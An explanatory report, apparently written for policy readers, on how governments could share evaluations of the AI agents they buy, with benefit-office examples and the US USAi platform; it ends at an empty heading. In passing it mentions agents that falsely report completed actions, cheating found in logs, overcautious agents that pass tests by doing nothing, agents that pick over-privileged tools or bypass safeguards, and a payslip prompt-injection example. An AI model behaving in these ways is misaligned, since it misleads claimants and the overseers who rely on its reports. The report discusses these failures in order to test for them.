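# Shared Government Testing of Procured AI Agents

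## What does it mean for governments to share tests of the AI agents they buy?

Shared government testing of AI agents means that public bodies buying the same kind of AI system share their tests of it and what they learn from testing and daily use. An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a task using software tools, with limited human direction. For example, a chatbot can explain how to claim a benefit, while an agent can open the claim, look up the claimant's records, ask the claimant for a missing document and enter a decision.

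Public bodies have begun to use AI agents. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* (2026), a trade-press article, describes agents handling permits, benefit claims and document checks. It also reports that more than half of US federal agencies are planning agent pilots, while fewer than a third have an oversight framework. Many of these agencies use the same few vendors. The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and shared services for US federal agencies. In August 2025, it reported agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for government-wide use, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of the US Congress. Agencies that use the same product can each test it alone, or they can divide the testing and share the results.

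### Three agencies and one agent

Suppose three agencies in one country buy the same agent from one vendor to process benefit claims. The Pensions Office applies one national rule to tidy digital records. Its agent may read claims and draft decisions, which a caseworker signs. The Housing Office pays rent support under limits that vary by district. Its agent may write to tenants and may approve small claims without a caseworker. The Disability Office holds medical reports, many of them scans in an old database. Its agent may sort claims and request documents but may not decide anything. A procured agent is the vendor's product as an office has configured it, so each office runs a different one.

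All three configurations use the same model, the trained network that produces text in response to text. A model alone has no memory between calls and stops once it has answered a prompt, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* explains. The software around the model is the scaffold (many writers say "harness"). It turns the model into an agent by giving it instructions, tools and memory, passing its requests to the tools and feeding the results back.

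The scores that vendors and researchers publish for models are an unreliable guide for an agency buying an agent, because they also depend on the scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, scored 45.9% on a set of programming tasks under a standard scaffold and 55.4% under Anthropic's own. In customer service, which is closer to benefits work, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) found in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* that changing only the scaffold shifted one model's score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. They ran only 15 tasks, once each, so the gap amounts to four tasks and the exact figure deserves little weight.

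The same researchers found a more instructive failure in one of their own tests, in which agents had to collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result without using the model. Two frontier models tied at 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no AI model scored 96.8. When the researchers had the model make those decisions and checked the submitted records against the true ones, eight models that had looked alike scored from zero to 0.974.

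The scaffold matters more for some tasks than for others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly the same models rank under different scaffolds. Its estimates range from 0.15 on one web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, with wide margins of error. It advises buyers who are testing a deployed system to treat the scaffold as part of that system. Permissions are also part of the system because they affect what happens when the agent makes a mistake. An agent that misreads a payslip at the Pensions Office gives a caseworker a bad draft, but one that does so at the Housing Office can send out money.

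### One test, from task to record

A test of an agent begins with a task, which consists of a fixed starting point, an instruction and a definition of success. Suppose the Housing Office wants to know how the agent treats a tenant whose income has risen and whose file carries a fraud flag. A caseworker must review the flagged claim, and the tenant must not learn of the flag. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models and develop testing methods, have run a very similar test. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by the Singapore and Korean institutes. In one of its twelve scenarios, an agent had to process a refund for a customer with an internal risk flag.

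The next part is the test environment, a replica of the workplace where mistakes do no harm. The two institutes mostly used mock or local copies of databases, file systems and email. They included irrelevant and sensitive material because real systems contain plenty of both. A separate AI model played the customer and gave short answers, so the agent had to ask for the information it needed. The Housing Office would fill a copy of its claims database with invented tenants and connect it to a mailbox that doesn't deliver messages.

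The agent then works in a loop. It reasons about the next step, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats the process until it finishes or reaches a limit, which Singapore set at 60 steps. In the housing test, it might open the claim, look up the district's rent limit, notice that a payslip is missing, write to the tenant and change the status of the claim. A log records every step. Testers need the log because an agent can reach a correct final answer and still make mistakes along the way. In the Korean runs of the refund scenario and a similar one about a late delivery, two of the three agents met between 83% and 98% of the criteria for doing the job correctly, but at most a fifth of their runs were free of data-handling failures. Testers can also find cheating in the logs, and NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, advises evaluators to look for it.

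To score the log, Baek and colleagues wrote between 5 and 15 yes-or-no criteria for each task. They kept the criteria factual because a judge, here another AI model, can say whether an email contained a password more reliably than whether it contained "sensitive information". If the agent never sent the email, they marked the criterion as not applicable, so that an agent could not earn a safety score by failing early. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* adds that testers should check the state of the database and not the agent's account of it, since an agent can report that it has booked a flight when no reservation exists. Anthropic also recommends repeated trials, since an agent that succeeds three times in four will succeed on three attempts in a row only about 42% of the time. An agent this inconsistent could treat benefit claimants with identical circumstances differently.

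Last, the testers write a configuration record, a note of exactly what they tested. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten governmental members, tells evaluators to keep the model version, the provider, the version of the test code and all settings. It warns that two providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. The guide mainly concerns tests of models. For an agent, the record also needs the scaffold, tools, permissions, instructions and date. An agency that receives a single result without this record can do very little with it, because results can differ between test set-ups. In the Singapore–Korea exercise, the institutes shared scenarios, models and scoring criteria but built their set-ups separately. On the six scenarios from Singapore,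 one agent was fully correct and fully safe in 58% of runs in one set-up and 35% in the other.

### What agencies can share, and with whom

The Housing Office can now share its evaluation suite and results with its neighbours. The suite consists of tasks, test environments and scoring rules, which others can run on their own agents. The results are its scores, with their configuration records. It could also share red-team findings, which are weaknesses found by deliberately trying to make the agent fail or misbehave. For example, people hired to attack the agent might discover that a hidden sentence in an uploaded payslip makes it approve the claim. Such findings become outdated. Testers at NIST found that an upgraded model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, but the success rate jumped when they designed new attacks for it.

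An incident report describes harm or a near miss that occurred while an agent was in use or being tested. Today people share much of this knowledge informally. For example, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) reports that Nikki Budzinski, a member of Congress, said some employees of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) say claims-processing technologies produce incorrect information. An incident report would add the product, its version, the type of claim and the effect of the error.

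Pooling means making any of this material available to other public bodies. It may be open to the agencies of one government, to several governments or to the public, and the benefit to the three offices depends on which group has access.

| | Agencies of one government | Several governments | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation suites | A common core of mock claims, to which each office adds its own rules | Tasks on problems that recur everywhere, such as leaks of personal data | Outsiders can spot faulty tasks, but vendors can train on them |
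| Results | The Disability Office sees how the agent did at the Housing Office before it buys | Early evidence on a product new to the country, from a different legal setting | Claimants and legislators can question a poor score |
| Red-team findings | All three offices can close the payslip loophole in the same week | Warning of an attack that testers abroad saw first | Independent researchers can help with a fix, and fraudsters can read the recipe |
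| Incident reports | A near miss at one office prompts a check at the other two | Rare failures show up sooner among more claims | Claimants learn of errors that may affect them |

Governments already do some joint testing of AI agents. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes an exercise in which several countries tested agents for data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity risks to improve test methods, not to rank products. Using another government's test suite is a smaller step than reliance, in which one public body accepts another's result instead of repeating the test.

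### Where test evidence enters a purchase

Test evidence is useful only if it arrives before a decision is made. A public purchase involves several decisions, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum on US federal purchasing from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, calls for some form of testing or review at most of them.

When an agency invites bids, it describes what it needs and how it will judge them. OMB asks agencies to seek demonstrations in conditions close to those of actual use. Officials responsible for the VA's claims system, Automated Decision Support, told GAO that they had struggled to set good criteria because they lacked the expertise. A test suite from another benefits agency would give them draft criteria.

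Before the award, agencies must test the proposed systems "to the greatest extent practicable". The contract also determines what the agency can test later, so it has to secure access and time for regular evaluation, perhaps every quarter or twice a year. OMB wants agencies to run independent evaluations on data that resemble their real cases and that the vendor cannot see. Keeping the data from vendors limits how widely a test suite can be shared. Testing terms left out of a contract are hard to add afterwards. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), short of time, used an existing contract to buy a planning tool and then could not require the vendor to test it after the award.

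Acceptance is when the agency decides whether the delivered agent, now connected to the agency's records and permissions, may go live. A US agency needs a formal authorization to operate at this stage. This is the Housing Office's first chance to test the agent it will actually run, since the bidders demonstrated more generic agents.

A new model version or an added tool changes the agent, so earlier test results may no longer apply. OMB encourages agencies to require that vendors meet performance standards before deploying a new version, or return to the old version if the new one falls short. It also suggests that contracts require notice of new features. GAO found that maintenance software bought by GSA came with a chatbot that nobody had specified.

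When a contract is up for renewal, the agency weighs the agent's record against its cost. FEMA staff had noticed that a vendor's damage-assessment model had difficulty telling types of dwelling apart, but the agency kept the system for another twelve months. The staff had not written the problem down, so colleagues elsewhere who used the same contract might never have heard of it. FEMA has since retired the system.

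### The case for pooling and the case against

One reason to pool tests is to avoid duplicated work. Three offices that buy the same agent will otherwise build three sets of mock claims and compete for the few people who know how to build them. Officials at all five agencies that GAO studied reported limited access to specialists such as data scientists and software engineers. They also said that they had worked out on their own how to buy AI, and that lessons from other federal buyers would have helped. Sharing test suites and results lets the specialists' work serve more purchases. Sharing findings and incident reports warns offices earlier. The Pensions Office can learn of the payslip attack before anyone tries it there, and the three offices together may spot a pattern in a failure that affects one claim in fifty thousand, which each might otherwise dismiss as a fluke.

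One argument against sharing tests is that the three offices apply different rules to different records with different permissions, so a pass at one may mean little at another. FEMA's staff, for example, expected their damage model to be less accurate on images from regions outside its training data. NIST officials told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not yet exist, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". Secrecy also makes sharing difficult, because logs and incident reports may contain claimants' data, attackers could use red-team findings as instructions, and vendors may object to the release of any of this material. Sharing a test also risks spreading its errors to every office. Zhang and colleagues found that the original scoring program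 in their trade-records test gave invented records the same 0.987 as correct ones because it checked only the form of the submission. If one office wrote such a scorer, its testers might catch the fault when another office's independent test gave a different result, but they would lose that check if all three offices used the same scorer.

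## Can one agency rely on another agency's test results?

Suppose the Pensions Office runs its agent on 1,000 mock claims and finds that it mishandles 5% of them. The Housing Office is about to install the same product and would like to use that figure instead of running its own tests. How well the figure applies to housing claims depends on how similar the two deployments are. They may differ in model version, scaffold, tools, permissions, data, users and language. Researchers have measured the effect of most of these differences, but mainly on programming and customer-service tasks, which only partly resemble benefits work.

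### A different scaffold or different tools

Which scaffold works best depends on the model inside it. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks (public sets of test tasks) in programming, web browsing, science and customer service. On one set of web-browsing tasks, Anthropic's models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI's with another, so an agency can't apply one standard correction for a scaffold to every product. Scaffolds built for one kind of task also beat a general-purpose scaffold in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing research papers and in 11 of 12 on fixing software. If the vendor tailored the Pensions Office's scaffold to pension rules, that office's score probably overstates how well the standard version, which the Housing Office would start with, would perform.

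Studies disagree about how much the scaffold matters. *AlphaEval* (2026), which took 94 tasks from companies that use agents in their business, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 64.4 in one scaffold and 53.5 in another. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found gaps of up to 29.8 percentage points between scaffolds running the same model on a public programming leaderboard. But *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found a small effect when it ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task.

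Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of measure. If an agent passes 45% of tasks in one scaffold and 55% in another, the scaffold explains only 1% of the variation in outcomes, because each task is scored pass or fail and most of the variation is between individual tasks. A buyer would still care about the ten-point difference. Even in the SWE-Bench Pro V2 experiment, one of the three models scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one scaffold than in the other two.

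*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) divides an agent's ability into parts due to the model, the scaffold and the particular pairing of the two. Among programming agents whose models had run in several scaffolds, the model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 14% and the pairing for 5%. These shares rest on only ten models and ten scaffolds, and the scaffold's share could be anywhere from 2% to 39%. In a larger set of agents working in a computer terminal, the shares were 88%, 8% and 4%. One model's results are therefore a poor guide to another's. When Bulut predicted a pairing's success rate from its model's and scaffold's results elsewhere, the prediction was off by 4 to 7 percentage points on average. That may be accurate enough to rule out a weak bidder, but not to determine whether the Housing Office's agent will fail on 5% of claims or 10%.

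Averages can also hide large effects on single products. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, on topics such as social bias and flattery, and scored 60,112 answers. Two scaffolds lowered the average safety score by less than a point. A third, which splits each question among several calls to the model, lowered it by 7.3 points, largely because most of the pieces no longer included the multiple-choice options. On the flattery questions, this scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised that of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8. Gringras also found that switching the same questions between multiple-choice and open form, each with a suitable scoring method, changed safety scores by about 5 to 20 points on three of the benchmarks. Two offices that score their tests differently may therefore get different results for agents that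 behave alike.

Tools change scores too. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* lists a case in which cutting an agent's tools from fifteen to two raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. Permissions are a harder problem, because they determine which failures are possible. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) describes a test for one such failure, with 544 scenarios. The agent gets six tools that can each do the job, but three of them grant wider access than necessary, change more than necessary or bypass a safeguard. The ordinary tools return a temporary error on the first call, and the testers watch whether the agent tries again or switches to a riskier tool. The Pensions Office could never observe this failure because its agent can only read claims and draft decisions, so its clean record is not evidence about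 an agent that can approve payments.

### Different claims, claimants and languages

Agents' scores vary widely with the kind of work. In AlphaEval, they ranged from 62.0 on technology research to 30.0 on human resources, a difference about three times the gap between the two scaffolds.

Test results also depend on the mix of cases within one kind of work. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined ten agent benchmarks in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. In seven, success on a task did not reliably require the skill being tested, and in seven the scoring could misjudge the outcome. One of these, a customer-service benchmark, includes requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and counts a refusal as correct if the database stays unchanged. An agent that does nothing passes all of these tasks. They make up 38% of the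 airline tasks but only 6% of the retail tasks, so that agent would score far higher on the airline tasks. An overcautious agent would similarly score too well in tests at a benefits office where many claims need no action.

Agencies can correct for part of this if they share results by type of case. Suppose the Pensions Office's agent fails on 2% of complete claims and 12% of claims with missing documents, and 30% of its claims have missing documents. Its overall failure rate is 5%. If 60% of housing claims have missing documents, the same two rates imply a failure rate of 8% there. The Housing Office can calculate this before it runs any tests, but only if the Pensions Office has shared both rates and not just the overall rate.

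The people who use an agent also affect its success. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared customers simulated by AI models with 451 people who played customers in 165 customer-service tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, which tended to volunteer information and seldom lost patience. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), an agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of attempts by speakers of African American Vernacular English on the same 18 retail tasks. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 points. Most groups had about 40 people, and the study found no significant differences between young adults in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate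 may therefore differ more between the publics of two agencies in one city than between those of two countries.

When agencies work in different languages, the language of the rules and records affects results more than the language of the conversation. *SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) translated a customer-service benchmark into five languages used in Southeast Asia, one layer at a time. Average success was 62% in English and 61% when only the conversation was in another language. It fell to 55% when the tool descriptions were translated instead, although only two of the three agents took part in that stage, and to 51% when everything was translated, including policies and databases. Success was lowest in Thai, at 45%, and highest in Mandarin, at 58%. Retail was one model's best kind of task in English, at 59%, but its worst in full translation, at 25%. *MAPS* (2025), which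 covers eleven languages besides English, also found stable results on mathematics and lower ones on tasks that consist mostly of prose, as benefits work does.

These studies used different tasks and models, so their figures support only a rough ranking of what makes another agency's results unreliable. New permissions are the most serious problem, because they allow failures that the first agency could not have seen. Different claims and fully translated rules and records come next. A change of scaffold often lowers scores by only a few points, but an agency can't tell in advance whether its own product is an exception.

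### How many local tests a borrowed result is worth

Two errors separate the Pensions Office's 5% from the true failure rate at the Housing Office. The first is chance, because another 1,000 mock claims would have given a slightly different figure. For a failure rate p measured in n tests, the variance of this error (its average squared size) is p(1−p)/n. The second is the real difference between the offices. Let τ stand for the standard deviation of that difference, which is roughly its typical size. If the two errors are independent, the variance of the borrowed figure as a forecast is

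p(1−p)/n + τ²

If the Housing Office ran m tests of its own, it would face only the chance error, p(1−p)/m. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of local tests that would be as informative as the borrowed result:

m = p(1−p) / [p(1−p)/n + τ²]

With p = 5%, p(1−p) is 0.0475, so the chance term for 1,000 tests is 0.0000475. If τ is 2 percentage points, τ² is 0.0004, more than eight times as large, and the 1,000 borrowed tests give about as much information as 106 local ones. If τ is 5 points, they give about as much as 19.

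| Tests at the Pensions Office | Worth in local tests if τ = 0 | If τ = 2 points | If τ = 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 54 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 106 | 19 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 117 | 19 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 119 | 19 |

More testing at the Pensions Office reduces only the chance term, so the value of its result cannot exceed p(1−p)/τ². The values of τ here are illustrative, not measured. The formula also assumes that housing claims are equally likely to be easier or harder than pension claims. If they are usually harder, the borrowed figure is too low as well as imprecise.

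*Agent Evaluation Reliability* found a similar ceiling in real data. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of its model rankings by at most 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one helped more, raising the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Agencies can also gain from variety, because part of the gap between the two offices comes from peculiarities of the Pensions Office, which tend to cancel out in an average over many offices. If offices' failure rates scatter independently around a common mean, results from a large number of offices can raise the ceiling from 119 local tests to about 237. A ceiling remains because outside tests cannot remove the Housing Office's own peculiarities.

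Another agency's test results are more useful for comparing agents than for predicting an agent's failure rate. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) predicted agents' full scores from small sets of tasks, across eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds. When the scaffold was new, predictions of the exact score got worse, but predictions of the agents' order remained accurate. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, rankings of complete agents, meaning fixed pairs of model and scaffold, had a reliability of at least 0.94, while rankings of models regardless of scaffold were less reliable. The Housing Office could reasonably use its neighbors' results to shortlist complete agents, even if it would not trust them to predict the winner's failure rate.

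### Why pooling is better at finding shared faults

Suppose a fault in the vendor's software affects every buyer and shows up in one test task in 500. The probability of seeing it at least once in n tests is 1 − (1 − 1/500)ⁿ. An office that runs 200 tests has a 33% chance of seeing it. If five offices each run 200 different tests and share what they find, there is an 86% chance that at least one of them sees it. The calculation leaves out τ because the fault is the same everywhere and one confirmed sighting is enough to alert all five offices.

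Pooling is therefore better for finding shared faults than for estimating local failure rates. But the five offices get 1,000 separate chances to find a fault only if their tests differ and their scoring can recognize it. If they all run the same 200 tasks, repetition may expose a fault that occurs at random, but not one triggered only by an unusual kind of claim missing from those tasks. And if the fault is in the Housing Office's own link to its rent database, the other four offices' tests add nothing to its 33%.

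### How agencies could measure the difference between them

To estimate τ, several offices would run comparable tests on their own agents and subtract the part of the spread in failure rates that chance explains. Suppose five offices run 1,000 tests each, and their failure rates average 5% with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. Subtracting the squares (4.4 − 0.5) and taking the square root leaves a real spread of 2.0 points. The typical difference between two offices, τ, is about 1.4 times that, or 2.8 points.

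Testing at five offices gives only a rough estimate of the spread in results. A measured spread of 2 points would be compatible with a true spread of about 1.2 to 5.7 points. The choice of tests also matters. Running one common suite at every office captures differences in configuration, but each office has to add its own kinds of claim for the tests to reflect differences in data and users.

The offices would also need to repeat some runs. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, one agent ran twice on the same 15 customer-service tasks with identical settings, and its success rate was 73% the first time and 87% the second. Without repeats, an analyst could mistake this noise for a difference between offices. *MedicalHarness* (2026) avoids this by running every model in every scaffold several times and dividing the variation in scores among the model, the scaffold, their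 interaction and the repeated runs. Agencies could use the same design to learn which differences between them matter most, and so which ones they can accept when relying on another agency's results.

Published figures don't give τ directly. For example, Bulut's prediction errors of 4 to 7 points are for tasks that agents pass about half the time, and a failure rate near 5% has less room to vary.

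### What to record, and when to test again

The second column of the table below lists what the configuration record should contain, and the third lists the changes that should prompt a new test.

| Part | What the record should hold | What should prompt a new test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider, exact version, hosting company, reasoning setting | A new version, host or setting, or an unexplained change in behavior |
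| Scaffold | Version, instructions, memory, limits on steps, text and retries | A change to any of these |
| Tools and permissions | Each tool and its description, the records it can open, the actions it can take without approval | A new tool or wider permission, before it goes live |
| Data and rules | Types of case and their shares, record formats, version of the rules | A new benefit, a rule change, a new database or a different mix of cases |
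| Users and language | Who took part, whether people or a named model played them, the language of conversation, tools and records | A new group of users or a new language |
| Test | Suite version, scoring method, number of runs, failures by type of case, dates | A correction to a task or to the scoring |

Some of these entries are easy to overlook. Reasoning settings control how much a model deliberates before it acts, and Kapoor and colleagues found that a higher setting failed to improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Limits on how many tokens (word fragments) an agent may process can also reduce its performance. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites cybersecurity tests in which performance kept rising up to 50 million tokens. The test environment can also change. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of 46 web-browser tasks in one benchmark had stopped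 working because the websites had changed, which lowered one agent's score on them by 28 points.

The model version is the hardest entry to verify. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, studied nine AI model providers. All nine offer dated or numbered versions, but none publishes enough information for an outsider to confirm that the model it serves is the one it evaluated. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, replaced the model behind "deepseek-chat" several times without changing the name.

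An agent's behavior can change even when its version stays the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared a hosted model's answers in June and August. One bias had halved, a related one had not changed, and the model had begun to refuse two questions about veterinary cases. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test of safe encoding the next. Ordinary randomness might explain that single failure, but an agency that never repeats its tests would miss both randomness and real changes in behavior. The record therefore needs dates and a small, fixed set of cases that the agency runs regularly, whether or not the vendor has announced a change.

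*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple statistic for such a set: the share of requests whose type of outcome changes between versions. For a benefits agent, the types might be approving a claim, asking for a document and passing the case to a caseworker. If 6 of 200 cases change type after an update, the statistic is 3%. Testers can then inspect those six cases, but some of the changes may be improvements, so the statistic isn't a failure rate. It would also miss an agent that still approves a claim but now pays the wrong amount, so testers have to score the answers too. *RADE* also recommends testing each update on fresh cases of a different kind as well as the fixed ones.

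Some changes need only a partial test. If a spelling is corrected in the agent's instructions, running the fixed set may be enough, but a new model needs the whole suite. If the agent is given a new permission, the agency has to write new tasks, because the old suite contains none that use it.

### Adding a short local test

The Housing Office can run a short test of its own and combine the result with the Pensions Office's, weighting each by the number of local tests it is worth. Suppose the Housing Office's agent fails on 6 of 50 housing claims, or 12%. If τ is 2 points, the Pensions Office's 5% counts as 106 tests against the local 50, and the combined estimate is about 7%. If τ is 5 points, the 5% counts as only 19 tests, and the estimate rises to about 10%. A large gap between the two results also suggests that the offices differ more than assumed, in which case the local result should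 get still more weight.

Shared results can make the local test shorter. Bulut used earlier agents' results to estimate the difficulty of 500 programming tasks, then tested further agents on only 25, choosing each task to match the agent's performance so far. The estimates differed from the full score by 3.2 points on average, compared with 7.0 points for the plain success rate on 25 random tasks. To rank agents, Ndzomga suggests a simpler rule of using only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts passed, which cuts the number of tasks by 44% to 70%. Both methods need results for each task, so an agency that publishes only its total score leaves out the results that would help other agencies most. Both also assume that tasks that were hard for other agents will be hard for this one, and the Housing Office should check that on its own claims.

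A test meant to find failures needs a different selection of tasks. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) used an AI model to select a fifth of the tasks, and this found more failures than random selection on all ten benchmarks. Such a sample would exaggerate the failure rate because it contains so many likely failures, so the office should keep it separate from the sample it uses for estimation. Zhou and colleagues recommend a third component, in which people repeat a smaller set of the tasks already tested with simulated users, including easy and hard ones.

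The Housing Office should spend most of its local tests on tasks the Pensions Office's agent never did, such as applying district rent limits, writing to tenants and approving small claims. A short test of these tasks may not be enough. If the agent approves 50 mock claims without a mistake, its true error rate could still be almost 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To rule out a rate above 1%, the office would need about 300 correct approvals in a row. Until then, it can have a caseworker sign each approval.

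## What shared testing do governments already run for the AI they buy?

Governments already share methods and tools for testing AI, but they share few results. Most of the testing covers models or chat assistants, whereas the Housing Office needs to know about an agent with its own tools and permissions. In the United States, federal agencies can test models on a shared platform called USAi. When GSA launched USAi in August 2025, it said agencies could use the platform to evaluate new technologies "without duplicating resources".

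### How an agency compares models on USAi

USAi grew out of a chatbot GSA built for its own staff. FedTech's *Tech Trends 2026* (2025) describes three parts. Employees use a chat window to question models from several companies. An agency's software can send requests to the same models through a programming interface. Managers use a console to decide who may use which model, track costs and compare models. By April 2026, the platform offered models from OpenAI, Amazon, Meta, Google, Microsoft, xAI and Anthropic, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA to require agencies to pay for USAi* (2026).

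GSA evaluates each model three times before listing it, according to FedScoop's *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says* (2025). The first evaluation checks for unsafe output such as hate speech, the second measures how well the model answers questions, and the third is a red-team exercise. Agencies then see the models' scores side by side, including a measure of bias. They can also write their own tests in the console. The Pensions Office, for example, could load 300 questions about pension rules, put them to every model on the platform and drop the weakest before inviting bids.

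The vendors would not see those questions. GSA manages the platform and runs the models with cloud providers authorized under FedRAMP, the federal security program for cloud services. Under GSA's *USAi Trial Privacy Policy*, the model vendors have no access to prompts, responses or uploaded documents. An agency can therefore follow OMB's advice to test on data that the vendor has not seen, without building its own secure test environment.

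However, an agency that buys an AI product usually gets more than a model. GSA has also negotiated government-wide offers for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*). Those products come with their vendors' scaffolds, while USAi puts the models behind GSA's own chat window. Gringras found that a scaffold can change a model's safety scores, so a bias score from USAi may not hold for the vendor's product. An agency could connect its own agent to USAi's programming interface and test it. That would be useful if it plans to run that agent, but the agency would learn less about one it plans to buy.

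### What other agencies can see

Each agency gets its own copy of USAi. David Shive, GSA's chief information officer, told FedScoop that GSA deliberately walls off each copy and cannot see usage data from other agencies' staff. Under the trial privacy policy, an agency's administrators can read that agency's logs for a limited time before the platform automatically deletes them. An agency that wants to keep the evidence behind a test result, or show it to another agency later, has to save it before the logs are deleted.

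GSA's *Console* page offers agencies the USAi team's tests and benchmarks, so the Pensions Office and the Housing Office could both start from the same tests. The page does not describe a way for agencies to share their custom tests or the resulting scores with each other. If the Pensions Office found that a model often overlooked a missing payslip, the Housing Office would learn of it only if someone told it.

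GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, said that GSA works with data on which agencies adopt AI tools, what they use them for, how many people use them and how the tools affect the agency's work. The content that agencies put into the tools stays private, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA aims to publish results on USAi program, official says* (2026). Another agency could learn from these data that a tool is popular for summarizing documents, but not how often the summaries are wrong.

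User ratings come closer to a measure of quality. In FedScoop's *GSA AI chief says USAi has become like 'code development' between agencies*, Shive said that GSA asks users to rate responses and ranks the model providers on the results. The ratings also show which model suits which kind of question, such as questions about purchasing or buildings. It is unclear whether this ranking draws on every agency's ratings, because under the privacy policy each agency manages its own ratings data. Ratings are also weak test evidence because users can miss factual errors. A caseworker can tell that an answer is badly written, but may give a thumbs up to a fluent answer that applies last year's rent limit.

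Agencies have good reasons to keep their data separate, because doing so protects claimants' records and staff members' questions. But failure rates by type of case contain no names or documents. The Pensions Office could release its rates for complete and incomplete claims, with a configuration record, without releasing any logs. USAi already has the common environment in which agencies could produce such figures in a comparable form.

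### A report and a board that have not appeared

GSA has said it would make more of this public. In February 2026, Whitman told Nextgov/FCW that GSA would release a report on the first six months of USAi. Whitman also said GSA was in the early stages of forming a steering committee of representatives from participating agencies, who would give feedback on the platform and how to improve it. Whitman wanted the committee in place before a "State of the Union" for USAi.

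Neither the report nor the board seems to exist yet. USAi's public pages on the console and on partnerships don't include the report. Ryan Palmer, an architect of the platform, gave a talk on its progress at the end of October 2026, and FedScoop's account of the talk in *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (2026) mentions neither. GSA may still be working on both. For now, other governments and the public cannot check whether a shared platform has led to better purchases.

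The available figures are for how many agencies have joined, and they don't rise steadily. Whitman cited more than 20 in December 2025, GSA's April 2026 budget request gave 15, and an official said in June that more than 25 were taking part. Perhaps GSA sometimes counts agencies that have signed up and sometimes those that actively use the platform. As of June, GSA planned to add 60 more by the end of the year, according to MeriTalk (2026). *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026) gives a much lower target but cites MeriTalk for it, so 60 is probably right.

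There are no comparable figures for results. Whitman said in December 2025 that it was too early to judge the platform's effect. In a May 2026 panel discussion, Whitman said of the return on giving everyone a chatbot that "fundamentally, we don't know" (MeriTalk, 2026). The usage data did show a wide gap between heavy and light users, which led Whitman to favor paying for use over buying a license for everyone. This finding from a shared trial could save agencies money, but it concerns demand for the tools, not their accuracy. GSA's *Accelerating government AI adoption with USAi* presents the platform's impact through quotations from satisfied users, including a small agency that said it could not have had these capabilities without GSA.

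Such agencies now have to consider the price. In September 2026, GSA's website began to list a platform fee plus the cost of use. In October, GSA's *Partnerships* page said that the free trial had ended and that rates for the permanent service were still to come. Palmer argues that the service is worth paying for because GSA spares agencies months of security approval and handles purchasing and testing that each would otherwise repeat. Palmer said agencies running separate pilots had been "solving the same problems over and over and over again in different ways". A fee can keep the testing team employed, but it may also deter small agencies, which have the fewest testers and so would benefit most from GSA's.

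### What GSA and CAISI agreed to build

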